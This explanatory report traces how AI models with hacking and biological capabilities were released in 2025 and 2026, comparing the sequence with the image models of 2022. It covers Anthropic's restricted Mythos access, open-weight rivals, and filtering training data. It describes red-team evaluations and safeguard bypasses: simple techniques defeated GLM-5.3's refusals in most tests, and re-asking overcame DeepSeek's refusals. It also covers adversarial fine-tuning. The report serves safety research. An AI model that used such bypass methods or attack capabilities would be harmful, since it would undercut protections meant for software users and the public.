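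Most of the people who would have to do this work do not decide when to release a model. Protection benefits everyone a little, so each company or government has a reason to let others pay for it, and AI developers pay for only part of the damage their models may cause. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society against such risks, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to causes that include such defences, but even a well-funded developer cannot make a hospital install updates or a government replenish its vaccines.

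## 2025 and 2026: how releases of models with cyber and biological capabilities have gone

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking ability and let only selected organisations use it. A Chinese company published the weights of a partly comparable model 143 days later. In 2022, Stable Diffusion's release came 138 days after DALL-E 2's announcement, so releases of models with cyber capabilities have closely followed the 2022 sequence so far. There is less evidence on models with biological capabilities, and it is more mixed.

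### How Anthropic widened access to Mythos

Anthropic reported that its general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public but gave access to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). The aim was to give the software industry time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary, although he had welcomed what people could build with Stable Diffusion's open weights in 2022.

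The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

On 9 June, 63 days after the preview, Anthropic released two versions of a successor, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone could buy Fable 5, which passed risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, offered only to organisations that already had the preview. Anthropic set Fable 5's filter cautiously, so it also diverted some legitimate research questions.

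US export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved. The government could interrupt access because Anthropic had kept the weights. The export controls that Anna Eshoo suggested in 2022 would have come too late for Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

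On 9 November, Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale. It opened Mythos 5.2, which again uses the same underlying model, to security teams and life scientists who apply and pass its checks. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. OpenAI had widened access to DALL-E 2 by admitting more people to one service, whereas Anthropic sold most people a restricted version and reserved the dangerous abilities for vetted customers.

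### When rivals caught up

Closed rivals appeared almost immediately. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Mythos 5 on one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, so competition from another closed model did not make these abilities available to everyone.

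Open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of its main tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

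*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used the same network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, the strongest closed models gained full control of the target program about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did.

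The gap narrowed in August. The Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. It published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8 for Fable 5. On a test of building attacks it scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4 but still well behind the best closed models.

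In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues treated GLM-5.3 as the open rival they had expected. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but outside testers also found a large advance. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model. Irregular still placed it behind the leading models, so it is best described as a partial match for Mythos Preview.

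Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. That was about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

| Step | Images, 2022 | Cyber, 2026 |
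|---|---|---|
| Restricted preview | DALL-E 2, 6 April | Mythos Preview, 7 April |
| Strong closed rival | Midjourney opens to all after 98 days | GPT-5.5, the same month |
| Originator opens a filtered service to everyone | After 175 days | Fable 5, after 63 days |
| Open-weight rival | Stable Diffusion, after 138 days | GLM-5.3, a partial match, after 143 days |
| | | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a fuller match, after about seven months |
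| Less restricted version open to applicants | None | Mythos 5.2, after 216 days |

Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on 2 December that OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI concluded that the gap between closed and public models had broadly held, while the ability available to everyone had risen. The second finding matters more to someone defending a hospital or a small company, because attackers can use public models however far ahead the closed ones are.

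KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, about 30 times the graphics memory that Stable Diffusion needed at launch. Few people can run it at home, but people can rent computers, so the hardware requirement gives less protection than it first seems to. At list prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched or approached.

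Testing GLM-5.2 as published in June would not have revealed what further training could add by August. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights already had the starting point, though not Z.ai's methods or budget.

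### Was the danger overstated?

The early months after GLM-5.3's release encouraged sceptics. The model had been public for more than a month, with little visible effect, when Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought people had exaggerated in calling such a model a disaster in the wrong hands.

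Disclosures of critical software flaws then came in a wave that some people called "Black October", and several hacks were reported. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that the word "fine" might understate a costly period of repair. He noted that Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to develop a working attack on Firefox, but that a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

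The disclosures are inconclusive because companies that use AI to search their own software will also report more flaws, and flaws that defenders report can be fixed. A quiet first month is not very reassuring either. A month after Stable Diffusion's release, tools for making sexual fakes of private people had only begun to appear, and the nudification trade grew large the following year.

Defenders in 2026 also had a head start, which victims of fakes lacked in 2022. Project Glasswing's members used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure is for discoveries, not installed repairs, but it shows that restricting a model can give defenders time they are able to use. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 may help defenders too.

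### A discovery that two companies kept quiet

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

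They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Separate discovery limits how long the secret can last. If two companies reached such results within months of each other, a third with a similar model could too, and according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". If the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability also applied to this kind of mathematics, open-weight models might catch up around the time the two companies finish moving their systems. That lag is only a rough guide because AISI tested simulated attacks rather than mathematical research, and measured the lag between public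 releases, whereas these discoveries came from unreleased models.

The statement leaves open whether the companies found the same weaknesses, which would affect how many others remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches:

estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) ÷ number in both

Suppose each company had found four weaknesses. If all four were the same, the formula would estimate four in total, with none left to find. If only one were the same, it would estimate sixteen. More overlap would therefore be better news for defenders. However, the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and similar models probably look in similar places, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

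Even a careful announcement reveals to rivals that AI can find weaknesses of this kind. But the companies could hardly have urged everyone to replace working systems without giving a reason. Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

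This is the clearest case so far of competitors holding back together, and it resembles the remedy Bostrom and colleagues proposed, in which groups share evidence or defer to an institution. Conditions were favourable because only two companies are known to have had the results, neither could sell them as a product, their own systems were at risk, and a replacement already existed. Stability AI was in the opposite position in 2022, because openness was its strategy and other people bore most of the harm. The December agreement covers a set of findings, not the models that produced them. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they have not promised to stop releasing more capable models.

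### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI had faced the question of open weights itself in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models. Developers of image models had mostly tested their models as released, but OpenAI also tried to find out what someone could turn gpt-oss into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at biological tasks and, separately, at hacking exercises, then compared the resulting models with other open and closed models.

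The altered versions did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The biological results were closer. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, scored about the same. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

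Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. This argument considers only the marginal risk a model adds to that of existing open models, so the baseline moves with each release, and the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss.

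The gap of 1.2 points is also less informative than it seems. A test can no longer distinguish the leading models well when they all score close together and near the experts, and a written test cannot measure whether someone could do the laboratory work. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though its method was much stricter than any that developers of image or video models have described.

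Such tests may soon be inconclusive. Zhang writes that in February 2026, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still release the model with filters and monitoring, but a developer of open weights with equally uncertain evidence would have to make a decision it could not reverse.

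### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most promising safeguard for an open-weight model is one that persists in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data could provide such a safeguard. They built a multi-stage filter and trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data. They measured the models' dangerous knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. Then they simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats.

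The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering worked much better here than it did for image models, where fine-tuning quickly restored what developers had removed. The reason may be that an image model can combine two familiar things into a picture it has never seen, while detailed technical knowledge is harder to reconstruct from related subjects.

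The method has limits. A filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An attacker with more data or computing power could also train the model for longer. A much larger model may infer more from the material that remains, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot places in the three-trillion-parameter class, is more than 400 times the size of the models in the study.

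Some developers of specialised biology models have already left out some training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model whose weights it published in 2025. The model performed poorly on those viruses, but Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training restored part of the missing predictive ability. Prediction falls far short of designing a working virus, but the result is closer to the experience with image models than to *Deep Ignorance*. Leaving out data may protect against casual misuse but not against misuse by specialists who have the data.

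Moonshot tried something similar for hacking, cutting hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on its three new networks. The cut may have come too late, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already learned from its original data. Filtering is also harder for hacking. A model that can repair code can also find many ways to break it, so removing texts about hacking leaves most of the useful skill in place.

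### What the guidance recommends and what developers do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several layers of protection because no single safeguard has proved sufficient. Zhang lists them as measures during training, controls on the deployed model, monitoring after release, and society's defences. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of the deployment controls and monitoring. The report also accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

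The most specific guidance came in November 2026 from Tse and colleagues, at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai. It applies only to models near the frontier, so that small projects do not bear the same burden. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers define unacceptable outcomes, such as serious help with a biological attack, and early-warning signs that should trigger stronger measures. To judge how close a model is to those outcomes, developers should consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it would let them do and how well society could cope. The researchers left out the risk of humans losing control of AI because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

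Three months earlier, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after giving vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) called this the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so the researcher was not a disinterested judge, but the delay did depart from the practice of the video developers, none of whom had described a staged release.

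The protections were weak. Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, but only the trained refusals are part of the released weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that comparison, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

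Developers of open models are therefore adopting the least demanding measures, namely short delays, published test scores and refusals that users can remove. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests and Moonshot's data cut went further. None of these companies is known to have permanently withheld a model's weights because it found the model too dangerous, though the stricter thresholds would sometimes require this. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies regard withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

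### Where 2022 has repeated itself

| Part of the 2022 sequence | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer restricts access | Recurred | Recurred for Anthropic's strongest general models; many specialised tools were open from the start |
| A comparable open-weight model follows within months | Recurred, after five to seven months | Close on one test in 2025; too early to tell for the models of 2026 |
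| Users can remove the open model's safeguards | Recurred | Recurred in part; filtering before training held up better in language models |
| Almost nobody can use the delay | Did not recur | Too early to tell |
| Misuse becomes widespread | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The last row will be easier to fill in for cyberattacks than for biology. Hackers attack often enough that a large increase should show up in insurance claims, incident reports and the amount of money stolen within a year or two. Very few people attempt a biological attack, so several years without one would be weak evidence that open models had not made such attacks easier.
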